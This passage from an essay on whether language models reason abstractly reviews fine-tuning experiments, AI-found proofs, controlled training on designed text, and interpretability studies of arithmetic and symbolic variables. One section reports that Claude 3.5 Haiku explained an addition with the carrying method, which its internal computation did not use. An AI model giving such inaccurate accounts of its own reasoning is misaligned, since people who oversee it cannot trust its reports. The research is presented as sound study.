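Frieder's system makes it easier to see what the model learns during play. It tests ideas about the rules with short runs of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. Nobody trained the model's weights on the test games, so whatever it learned about a game had to be in its prompt or its files. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. An experimenter could start two fresh copies at a late level of a game and give only one the saved files.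 The difference between their results would show how much the system had learned from the earlier levels.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

What a model can do with a fact depends on where it learned it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new information in two ways. They either put it in the prompt or used it for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. They then asked questions that required the model to turn a fact around or combine it with another. Most of the material used invented words, so that the model couldn't have met the facts before:

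| Material | Amount | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 training examples | Choose the name that fits a description | Nearly perfect from the prompt, near zero from the weights |
| Comparisons | 100 facts, 10 examples of each | If femp are more dangerous than glon, are glon less or more dangerous than femp? | Somewhat better from the prompt |
| Syllogisms | 69 examples | If all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, how are yomp and troff related? | Much better from the prompt |
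| An invented version of real-world knowledge | 2,200 short documents about 110 categories | Reversals and deductions | Moderately better from the prompt |

The celebrity test offered four names, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The model scored close to that before fine-tuning, which is good evidence against contamination, and near zero afterwards. The training examples for some celebrities always put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by the film she directed, while those for others used both orders. Given a description, the fine-tuned model always chose a name that had followed a description in training, no matter whom the description fitted.

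A score far below chance, like the capuchin's with the off-centre trap, is a sign of a learned habit. Yet the same model answered almost perfectly when the information was in its prompt, so it could reverse a fact. It had that ability before the test, and the prompt supplied only the facts. A researcher who tested only the fine-tuned model would have been wrong about what it could do.

The fine-tuned model did better than chance on the syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word association could explain some of this. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may give "All X include Z" a high probability just because the words occur together. The same association gives wrong answers when "some" replaces "all". The model did much better when the statements were in its prompt.

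Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals in the invented body of knowledge, where facts supported one another. If a model learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can also use wings to connect eagles to birds. But when training gave only one fact about a category, the model performed poorly at inferring anything else about that category, and putting the material in the prompt helped very little.

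The researchers then gave a model the facts in its prompt, had it write out what followed from them, and added these inferences to the training examples. Fine-tuning on the larger set often worked better than putting the original facts in the prompt. The weights could therefore store a fact in a usable form, but training on one wording hadn't stored it that way.

The experiment used a single model, which is now old, and the invented words may have made its task harder. Learning from the prompt also isn't always more flexible. In experiments by Geerts and colleagues, small transformers ranked new pairs correctly when they had learned an order in their weights, but mostly failed when the order was in the prompt. Training on many overlapping comparisons can produce a ranking, whereas training on a name followed by a description doesn't teach a model to give the name when it sees the description.

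### Proofs that did not exist before

If nobody has solved a problem, a model can't retrieve the solution from its training text, but researchers have to check that the problem is really unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AIChief reports that the model had found solutions mathematicians had already published. In February 2026, OpenAI tested a model on research problems from experts who had already solved them, and judged that at least five of the model's proofs were very likely correct.

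By May, a general-purpose model had produced a clearly new result. It disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture that no arrangement of points gives many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a square grid does. OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October. The 1991 conjecture concerns how waves focus. A wave can become extremely concentrated, but only briefly, so at a typical moment the focusing is much milder. The proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of asking how little room it takes to turn a needle around.

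Known techniques contributed to these results. The Decoder notes that the unit-distance proof used tools from algebraic number theory, a field that seems remote from arrangements of points. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the local smoothing proof depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation, but mathematicians had already proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The models had been trained on a great deal of relevant mathematics, but they still had to find which parts of it fitted a problem that nobody had solved with them.

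Some problems may also have been easier than they looked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. A short solution can then go unnoticed. This would make a proof less impressive, but it wouldn't mean the proof was retrieved.

The number of attempts also matters. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model, a success rate of about 9 per cent. Some of these results covered only special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. For another proof, the model was prompted to divide the work among up to 64 agents. If 64 agents worked independently and each had a 2 per cent chance of finding a proof, there would be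 a 73 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

Multiple attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. Lean, a proof-checking program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it, and 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. A checker also lets a model find and correct faulty steps while keeping the rest. Without such corrections, a 500-step proof with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step would be right less than 1 per cent of the time.

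These proofs rule out the simplest lean explanation, that models only repeat or lightly adapt existing answers. A checker rejects an argument that merely resembles a proof, and luck won't produce hundreds of correct steps. The models also weren't just trying examples until one worked, since Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. A defender of the lean view can still say that the models recombine familiar techniques and keep what passes the check. If so, models should succeed mostly on problems whose solutions are close to published methods. Mathematicians could test this by comparing the solved problems with the roughly 3,600 unsolved ones.

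The abstract view explains more directly how a model can keep a long argument consistent in a new setting, but it has to explain why the same model fails on most of the problems. The mixed view predicts uneven results, and it would have more support if someone could predict which problems a model will solve. Outsiders can't easily study how the models found the October proofs, because only ten came with their prompts and summaries of the attempts. A model might have found the main idea at once or after many failures in the same session.

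Success in mathematics may not carry over to open-ended tasks, because mathematical answers are unusually easy to check. Developers can reward correct answers in training, which gives models a great deal of practice, and a checker can pick out the correct answer from several attempts. Both are harder when the task is to give good advice or write a history.

If a model does worse on open-ended tasks than in mathematics, it may reason well only where it has had the most practice, or it may reason equally well elsewhere but nobody can pick out its best attempts. Researchers could help separate these explanations by taking only the model's first answer to each problem in both kinds of task, without a checker, and having experts grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. Repeated attempts and checking would explain the gap if most of it disappeared, while differences in training would be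 a more likely cause if it remained.

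## Training models from scratch on designed text

Outside researchers rarely know what text a commercial model was trained on, but they can train their own model on text they choose. Animal researchers call the equivalent method controlled rearing. They control everything an animal experiences before the test, so they can trace its success to known experience.

### Chicks that had seen one object

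Newly hatched chicks suit this method because they can move about at once and need no parent. They also become attached to an object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it, which is called imprinting. Researchers can therefore test what the chicks recognise without rewarding them.

Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, hatched ten chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with a screen at either end. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that jumped between three views, 15 degrees apart. The researchers fed the chicks grain because it doesn't keep a fixed shape as an object does, and wore night-vision goggles to care for them in the dark.

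In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object, usually from a new angle. The other showed an unfamiliar object from the angle the chick was used to, so that it looked as much as possible like the image the chick had grown up with. The chicks still spent more time near the familiar object in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The effect is small, but each chick had 189 trials, and none could have learned about the new angles from other objects.

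Controlled rearing fixes a chick's experience but not what it inherits. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, separated experience from inheritance by using artificial networks. They built a virtual copy of a chamber in which 35 chicks had each seen a single object, then trained networks on images recorded by a simulated animal moving through it. With a simple classifier added, the networks distinguished the two objects from new angles 68.5 to 82.6 per cent of the time, depending on the learning method.

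But untrained networks with random weights scored between 60 and 76 per cent on the same test, and those with more layers did better. Some of the trained networks' success therefore came from their design. Nobody can run this comparison on chicks, because a chick that has seen nothing has no familiar object to recognise.

Language models suit controlled rearing even better than animals do, because a researcher can choose, remove or replace any sentence in the training text and train as many copies of the same network as the budget allows. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) defines the method as changing the data while holding the model constant.

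### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) tests whether a model can learn to accept such phrases without any in its training text.

The researchers began with 100 million words of text, which is closer to the amount a person encounters than to the amount used to train a commercial model. A search pattern found 2,448 examples of the construction, or about one in every 4,700 utterances. The researchers removed them all and repeated other sentences so that every model trained on the same amount of text. They then trained the same small network, with 97 million weights, three times on the full text and three times on the altered text, each time from a different random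 starting point.

The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated as acceptable and that did not appear in the training text. Each phrase competed with four damaged versions, such as "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The score for a phrase was

score = (1 / length) × log(probability given by the model / probability expected from word frequencies alone)

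Dividing by the expected probability keeps a phrase from scoring highest just because its words are common. The model got an item right only if the intact phrase scored higher than all four damaged ones.

Models trained on the full text got about 70 per cent right, and models that had read no examples of the construction got 47 per cent. Chance is 20 per cent, because the intact phrase has to score highest of five. Misra and Mahowald put it at 6.25 per cent by treating the four comparisons as independent, although the intact phrase takes part in all of them. Since 47 per cent is well above chance on either calculation, the models that had read no examples had learned much of the construction from other text.

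The search pattern might have missed some examples. In a final check by hand, it found 17 of 18, which suggests that it missed about 144 in the whole collection. The researchers therefore rewrote 300 of the examples in the full text, using a word order that English doesn't allow. This hardly changed the results, so a few hundred missed examples probably can't explain the 47 per cent.

Another version of the training text put every example in the order "five beautiful a days". Models trained on it scored 37 per cent on that order and about 43 per cent on the correct order, "a beautiful five days", which never appeared in their training text. Something else in ordinary English must have favoured the correct order.

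To find out what, Misra and Mahowald removed related phrases as well:

| Also removed | Example | Cases removed | Effect on the score of unseen phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern after words such as "the" | the beautiful five days | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A" before a plural quantity | a few days | 55,373 | Large fall |
| All plural quantities treated as singular, including the row above | six months is a long time | 62,744 | Large fall |
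| Most cases of "a" before an adjective | a beautiful day | 571,874 | Large fall |
| The same amount of unrelated text | Chosen at random | 571,874 | Smaller fall |

The last row is the essential control, because without it a fall in the score might only mean that the model had read less varied English. Removing phrases like "a few days" lowered the score more than removing about ten times as much unrelated text, so those phrases must have helped the model accept "a beautiful five days". They mattered much less when the text still contained direct examples.

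Variety also helped, as it had when pigeons learned a matching rule. The researchers split the 2,448 examples into two halves, one dominated by repeated phrases such as "a great many things" and the other full of rarer ones such as "a massive 108 years". Models trained with the varied half gave higher scores to new phrases.

The project took 114 training runs of about 21 hours each. No animal laboratory could raise 114 nearly identical animals and vary one experience at a time. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes another set of experiments on filtered text, in which models also generalised to constructions they had never read.

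The method works only if researchers can find the direct examples. A phrase with a fixed form is fairly easy to search for, but no search pattern will find every passage that contains causal reasoning. Even for grammar, *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) warns that it is hard to analyse and alter a large, mixed collection of text accurately enough to rely on the result.

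### Worlds made of invented facts

Researchers can avoid the search by generating all the text from rules. They then know exactly what the model was trained on, but the text lacks some of the patterns of real language. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) points out that the researcher usually decides how often each word and construction appears in an artificial language.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented a world of 2,000 entities with 20 random facts about each. Two facts could form a chain. For example, if Mira's boss is Olen and Olen's birthplace is Tarn, then Mira's boss's birthplace is Tarn. They trained a small transformer on all 40,000 single facts but used only 95 per cent of these to make two-step examples. The other 5 per cent appeared only as single facts.

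After about 14,000 training steps, the network got more than 99 per cent of its training examples right, but at most 9 per cent of new chains made from the first group of facts. When training continued for about 50 times as long, accuracy on the new chains rose to almost 100 per cent, a late jump called grokking. A researcher who stopped at 14,000 steps would have concluded that the network had only memorised its training examples.

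Wang and colleagues explain the jump by how much the network has to store. With N single facts and 7.2 two-step examples for each, a network that memorises everything has to store N + 7.2N = 8.2N items, while one that links facts needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 2N. The training procedure penalises large weights, so it should eventually favour linking, which requires less storage. The change should therefore be faster when there are more two-step examples per fact or when the penalty is heavier, and the researchers found both effects. Adding more facts at the same ratio made no difference.

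Accuracy on chains made from the remaining 5 per cent of facts stayed at zero even after 2 million training steps. The network looks up the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later layers. During training, it had stored in the later layers only the facts it needed there. When the researchers made the early and later layers share weights, the network slowly began to get these chains right. But *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that even networks with shared weights transferred to new facts less well than expected.

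Comparisons gave a different result. In this task, 1,000 entities each had values for 20 attributes, and the network had to compare two entities on one attribute, such as age. For 10 per cent of the facts, training included the value but never a comparison that used it. The network still learned to compare those values, again after long training. It could look up both values at once in the early layers, so it didn't need a second copy of the facts. Whether this kind of network applies a rule to facts it has only seen alone can therefore depend on the rule.

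In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the researchers reached a harsher conclusion from an even simpler world. They used strings of letters and two operations. "Shift" replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and "move" takes the first letter to the end. The model had to write the result of the first operation, then the final answer. These are the percentages it got right:

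| Operations in training | Operations in the test | Written step | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | Same as in training | 100 | 100 |
| Shift–shift, shift–move and move–shift | Move–move | 100 | 0.01 |
| Shift–move only | Move–shift | 0 | 100 |

Shifting and moving give the same answer in either order, which explains the third row. Shifting LAMP gives YNZC, and moving that gives NZCY. Moving first gives AMPL, and shifting that also gives NZCY. A model that always shifts first will therefore write the wrong intermediate step when asked to move first, but still reach the right answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a third operation for which order does matter, models trained on one order got nothing right in the other.

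Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed completely on strings of two, three, five or six letters. They tended to add or drop letters to produce working of the length they were used to. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning can be a "mirage", produced from patterns in the training data instead of logical inference. They support this with a mathematical bound:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + an allowance for sampling

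B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 to 1. The bound limits how bad performance can be, but it doesn't imply that performance must get worse. If no test problem could have appeared in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, so any result is consistent with it. This was true of Wang's comparisons between facts that the network had seen only individually in training, and the network learned to answer them.

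The letter experiments are strong evidence that these models had learned whole routines. But the models were trained on only two operations and at most three ways of pairing them, which did little to make them learn the operations as separate parts. After further training with about 0.015 per cent of the unseen kind of data, the models quickly learned the new combination. This speed would be surprising if they had to learn the combination from nothing, though it doesn't prove that they could have worked it out without the added data.

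### Models that stop at a date

A cut-off date removes a whole subject from real text without anyone having to search for it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computing.

A model trained on text from before 1931 can't have learned Python from that text. The researchers put a few Python functions in the prompt as examples and asked models of several sizes to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. Models trained on the old text did far worse than matching models trained on modern text, but they improved slowly with size. Their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

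In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But the model had 100 attempts, so it could have made that change by luck. Its first attempts at many different decoders would be more informative.

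Some text from after the cut-off date also gets into the training data, because old books can contain modern introductions and some modern documents carry the wrong date. The 13-billion-weight model has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. This is a serious problem for testing whether the model can predict history, but a much smaller one for the Python test.

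The twins' training texts differ in quality as well as date. Most old text comes from scanned pages, and transcription errors slow learning. In the researchers' experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70 per cent. Some of the gap between the twins may therefore come from transcription errors.

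Other teams have built similar models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one with 7.24 billion weights on text from before 1913. They also wrote a test of 2,344 historical events, partly to check whether the model's knowledge stops at the cut-off. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports similar work in classical Chinese, with a cut-off of 1840. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models limited to text from before 1918, and also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. A family like this allows a closer comparison than a pair of twin models. If the 1946 model has an ability that the 1913 model lacks, the text from the years between is the first place to look for its source.

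### Small models and large ones

Many of these networks are tiny compared with commercial models, which may learn differently. A distinction from the philosophy of science partly answers this objection. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) separates explanations of how something could happen from explanations of how it actually happens. A small model can provide the first kind without resembling the system of interest. Misra and Mahowald's results show that a model can learn a construction without reading examples of it, even if larger models learn it another way.

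This reply works better for successes than for failures. If a small network learns something without a certain kind of experience, that experience isn't necessary for learning it, but if the network fails, a larger one might still succeed without that experience.

Evidence from models of different sizes is therefore most useful for understanding the failures. Wang and colleagues found that larger networks needed fewer training steps but had the same trouble with chains. Zhao and colleagues trained networks with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights and found that increasing the size did not remove the failures. They found similar trends when they fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on the letter problems.

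These comparisons only partly answer the objection, because the larger networks learned the task from the same narrow text as the small ones. Commercial models are also trained on far more varied text, and variety helped Misra and Mahowald's models to generalise. Fine-tuning an existing model doesn't settle this either, because it can hide an ability, as it did when Gemini 1.5 Flash was tested on reversing facts.

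Wang's network also had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A commercial model can write "Mira's boss is Olen" before it looks up Olen's birthplace. Looking up the birthplace then becomes a new first step, which the early layers can handle. The network's failure with chains of facts is therefore better evidence about reasoning without written steps than about what a model can do when it writes them out.

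### Similarity or abstraction

A defender of the lean explanation can accept all these results and say that the models generalised by similarity, as pigeons do with tones. "A few days" resembles "a beautiful five days", so a model that has read the first may accept the second.

Removing the pattern "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, although it differs from the target by a single word. Removing phrases such as "six months is a long time" did more harm. These phrases look quite different from the target but, like it, treat a plural quantity as one thing. This suggests that the resemblance isn't only in the words. Simple models that predict each word from the previous one or three words got none of the test items right, so short runs of familiar words can't explain the result either.

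But the unseen phrases also became much less likely after a cruder change to the training text, which evened out how often adjectives and numbers followed "a" or "an". In the original text, adjectives did so about 15 times as often as numbers. The models seem to have combined a fairly abstract pattern with a simple tendency to predict an adjective after "a", which fits the mixed view.

Associative learning can also produce some abstraction. Jon-And and Michaud (2024), in *Opening the black box of language acquisition*, built a learner that reads a stream of words without punctuation and has to find where each sentence ends. It strengthens choices that lead to a correct sentence and weakens the others. They gave it no grammar, but it learned to group words into chunks and reuse them in new sentences. It needed an accurate memory for the order of words, which the researchers think other animals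 lack.

Wang's comparison task is harder to explain by surface similarity. Each entity was a single arbitrary symbol with randomly assigned values, so nothing about two symbols showed which entity was older. To compare ages that had never appeared in a comparison, the network had to use the values. An associative theorist could reply that training had made entities of the same age similar inside the network, so what it learned about one carried over to the others. This would still be generalisation by similarity, but the similarity would be in the entities' place in an order, which cannot be read from any single symbol.

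## What the inside of a model adds to the evidence

Researchers can check an associative theorist's suggestion that training made two symbols similar inside a network. They can record the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer, change some of them and run the same prompt again. This may help when a model's behaviour fits both the lean and the rich explanation, because the two explanations differ on how the model produced its answer.

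### How researchers find a mechanism

A language model processes its prompt in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer reads and adds to. Components called attention heads carry information from one token to another, and artificial neurons respond to patterns in the activations at a single token. Researchers give the model many versions of a task and look for heads or neurons whose activity changes with the feature they are studying.

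Such a correlation isn't enough, because a model can contain information it doesn't use. Pfungst faced the same problem with the questioner's head jerk and settled it by deliberately delaying the jerk.

Researchers can remove a component of a model by setting its activity to zero or to its average (ablation). They can also replace its activity with what the same component computed for another prompt (activation patching). Patching is often more informative because many kinds of damage will make a model fail, but a patch should push it towards a specific answer that the researchers named in advance.

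*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might just have learned to link Dallas with Austin. The researchers replaced the activity that represented Texas with activity for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model then answered "Sacramento". A direct link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so the model must have been using the state as an intermediate step. But the researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, and the model was using both routes at once.

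### Variables for meaningless tokens

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for a mechanism that doesn't depend on particular words. They gave models short patterns of random tokens. One prompt had the lines "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by the unfinished line "ks ixe". The answer is "ks", because under this rule, called ABA, the last item in each line repeats the first. Under the other rule, ABB, it repeats the second. Llama-3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, got 95 per cent of these problems right after two examples.

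Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that seem to solve the problem in stages:

| Heads | Position in the model | What they do with this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | Early layers | Match the second "iac" to the first and mark it as A, and do the same with "ptest" |
| Symbolic induction heads | Middle layers | Predict that the unfinished line will also end in A |
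| Retrieval heads | Late layers | Find the token that is A in the unfinished line, "ks", and output it |

To test whether the middle heads represent A and B rather than particular tokens, the researchers used pairs of prompts like this:

| | Original prompt | Source of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| First example | iac ilege iac | ilege iac iac |
| Second example | ptest yi ptest | yi ptest ptest |
| Unfinished line | ks ixe | ixe ks |
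| Rule | ABA | ABB |
| Correct answer | ks | ks |

Both answers are "ks". If the heads represent that token, copying their activity into the original prompt should change nothing. If they represent the variable, the patch replaces A with B, and the model should move towards "ixe", which is not the right answer to either prompt. The researchers measured the effect as

score = (ixe's lead over ks after the patch) − (ixe's lead over ks before it)

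Each lead is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two tokens. If "ks" had 9 and "ixe" had 5 before the patch, and they had 7 and 6 afterwards, the lead of "ixe" would rise from −4 to −1. The score would be 3, although the model would still answer "ks". Patching the early and middle heads shifted the raw scores towards the token that the variable predicted.

Yang and colleagues also made pairs in which the rule stayed the same and only the tokens in the unfinished line swapped places. In these pairs, patching the late heads changed which token the model favoured. The middle and late heads therefore carry different information, as the three-stage account requires. Ablation also supported the account. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any one group, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same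 layers instead, it fell that far only after they had removed almost all of the model's heads.

The same three stages appeared in both letter-string and word analogies, and in every model family tested except the old GPT-2, which also did poorly at the task. This is strong evidence that models don't solve such problems only by recalling similar text, because they could not have learned what follows "ks ixe" from any text.

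The variables aren't perfectly abstract, since the heads' activity also contains some information about the tokens. But a simple program trained on one set of tokens to read the rule from this activity was more than 98 per cent accurate with completely different ones. A more serious limitation is that A means little more than "the item in first place". A model can find it by detecting that two tokens match. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli would count matching as a first-order relation, and even ducklings respond to matching objects. The letter-string results go further because their relation is alphabetical order, but none of these tasks involves causes.

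Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families and found that they were working before the models became accurate. With one example in the prompt, accuracy was 17 per cent, but it rose to 88 per cent when Wessel patched in activity from prompts with more examples. One example is enough to tell ABA from ABB, so the models had been failing at a solvable problem even though they had most of the mechanisms needed to solve it. With no examples, patching raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent, but in that case the patch also supplied the rule.

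A patch can work on one kind of prompt and fail on another. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that the effects of function vectors can depend on the format of the prompt. Function vectors are internal summaries of a task that can change a model's answers. Yang and colleagues found that their middle heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors, so their results may also depend on format. An experimenter could check by stating the same patterns in ordinary sentences and repeating the patches, which would in effect be a transfer test on the mechanism.

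### The same scores from different mechanisms

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns to study what leads a network to develop variables. They then swapped each network's internal representation of A for that of B. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts on which the swap made the network give the answer that the opposite rule requires.

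Networks trained on 100 different tokens and two rules had a flip rate of 5 per cent when they first reached 95 per cent accuracy. Networks trained on the same number of tokens but ten rules had a flip rate of 95 per cent at the same point. Their test scores would not have shown this difference.

A mechanism of this kind should also affect behaviour, so Li and Webb tried another version in which each token always had the same role in training. For example, vowels might always be A and consonants always B. After "e k e", the new pair "o t" should be followed by "o", and after "e k k" it should be followed by "t". A network could get every training problem right without comparing any letters, by learning to repeat the first item of the pair when the example ends in a vowel and the second when it ends in a consonant. But given "k e k" and then "t o", it would answer "o" instead of "t".

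Networks trained this way with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when the researchers reversed the roles. Those with much larger vocabularies passed, so biased training doesn't always produce a shortcut. But passing isn't conclusive, because a network would also pass if it chose whichever new letter was the same kind as the last one, vowel or consonant.

Variables emerged even in a network with no attention heads. Li and Webb conclude that varied training data matters more than network design. But their networks reproduced only the first of Yang's three stages. They worked out the rule with symbol abstraction heads but applied it by a different method, so a large model and a small one can solve the same problem in partly different ways.

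### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Addition and subtraction have exact general procedures, so they are a good place to look for abstract reasoning. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four models, including two versions of Llama 3, solve such problems by other means. They gave each model problems such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the activity of individual components with their activity on unrelated problems such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far each replacement shifted the model from the first answer towards the second.

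In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads brought the numbers and the operator together, and neurons in the later layers produced the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to account for most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons had simple patterns of activity. One responded to subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded, for example, when a number was even or fell within a certain range.

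These neurons could solve the problem only together. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of all answers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 160, and a third those ending in 8. Then 158 gets support from all three, while 148, 168 and 178 each get support from two. The model answers 158 without borrowing a ten, which a child would do on paper. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

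The researchers sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons by type of rule, then removed the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems to which the missing rule applied, and by less on other problems. They also used the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons the model would need. Removing those neurons did much more harm than removing the same number of neurons with irrelevant rules.

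The problems that the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, so its errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons gave the correct answer less support in total. In Pythia, a model whose developers published copies from different stages of training, the rules accumulated gradually. They already explained most of its arithmetic at the earliest stage the researchers studied, and no late jump like the one in Wang's network replaced them.

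This is good evidence that these models had not learned the school method, but weaker evidence that they had learned no general method. The researchers decided which patterns to count as rules, and the parts of a general procedure can look like separate rules to someone who examines them one at a time.

### Two routes to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds by combining partial answers. Lindsey and colleagues traced its work on 36 + 59 and found two routes running in parallel:

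| Route | Information about the numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | One is near 36 and the other is near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |
| Both together | Near 92 and ending in 5 | 95 |

The rough route can be off by a few units without changing the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate of 92 still leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. When this method gives a wrong answer, it should therefore often be off by exactly ten. A person who forgets to carry also gets 85, but that mistake always makes the sum too small, and it can't happen in 31 + 44, where there is nothing to carry. If a model sometimes answers 85 to 31 + 44 too, the rough route explains the error better than a forgotten carry.

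When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but they found no sign that it had done this. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do them by whatever method reduces its errors. The rules that models stated for ConceptARC's grids may likewise not describe how the models solved them.

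The last-digit rule was narrow, but it didn't apply only to sums written with a plus sign. It was also active when Claude predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 0 would have appeared in 1959, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the activity for "6 plus 9" with that for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Claude had therefore transferred a piece of arithmetic to a problem that looked very different.

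These examples may not be typical. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present successes. Their diagrams of the routes come from a simplified copy of the model, so they treat the diagrams as hypotheses and test them by changing activity in the original.

### Rules or a calculator?

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a newer study that found a more general mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues (2026) gave the model plain sums and questions such as "What month is eight months after June?" The model used the same 28 neurons in one layer for all of them. The researchers had expected separate methods for months, weekdays and hours, because these repeat after 12, 7 and 24. For the June question, the model treated June as 6, added 8 to get 14, and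 only later converted 14 into February.

The neurons represent a number by its position on several circles, much as the hands of a clock represent a time. On a circle with five positions, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19. A circle with 20 positions separates these four numbers, and larger circles rule out other alternatives. The model uses circles with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions.

This result and the bag of heuristics may be partly compatible. A neuron that follows the circle with two positions would distinguish odd numbers from even ones, and one that follows the circle with ten would respond to the last digit. Each looks like a narrow rule on its own, but within the full set of circles, both are parts of a procedure that works for every sum in its range. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that such repeating patterns were only part of a larger collection of heuristics, so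 the disagreement is about how much of the model's arithmetic these patterns explain.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) disputes the assumption that a model represents a carry as either present or absent. It proposes that the model represents a continuous quantity and rounds it, with some noise. Errors should then be most common when the lower digits almost produce a carry, as in 347 + 252, where 47 + 52 is 99. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) proposes a way to measure how general the narrow rules are. It identifies the important neurons separately for symbols, word problems and computer code, then looks for neurons that appear in all three sets. A large overlap would favour a common method, while separate sets would suggest that the model had learned arithmetic separately for each format.

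### Can the mechanism decide?

Examining the inside of models has overturned conclusions drawn from their behaviour, in both directions. Queloz and Beckmann describe a GPT-2 model that reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative. In 2025, Eshuijs and colleagues found that some of its attention heads used actors' names, and that swapping a name often reversed the classification.

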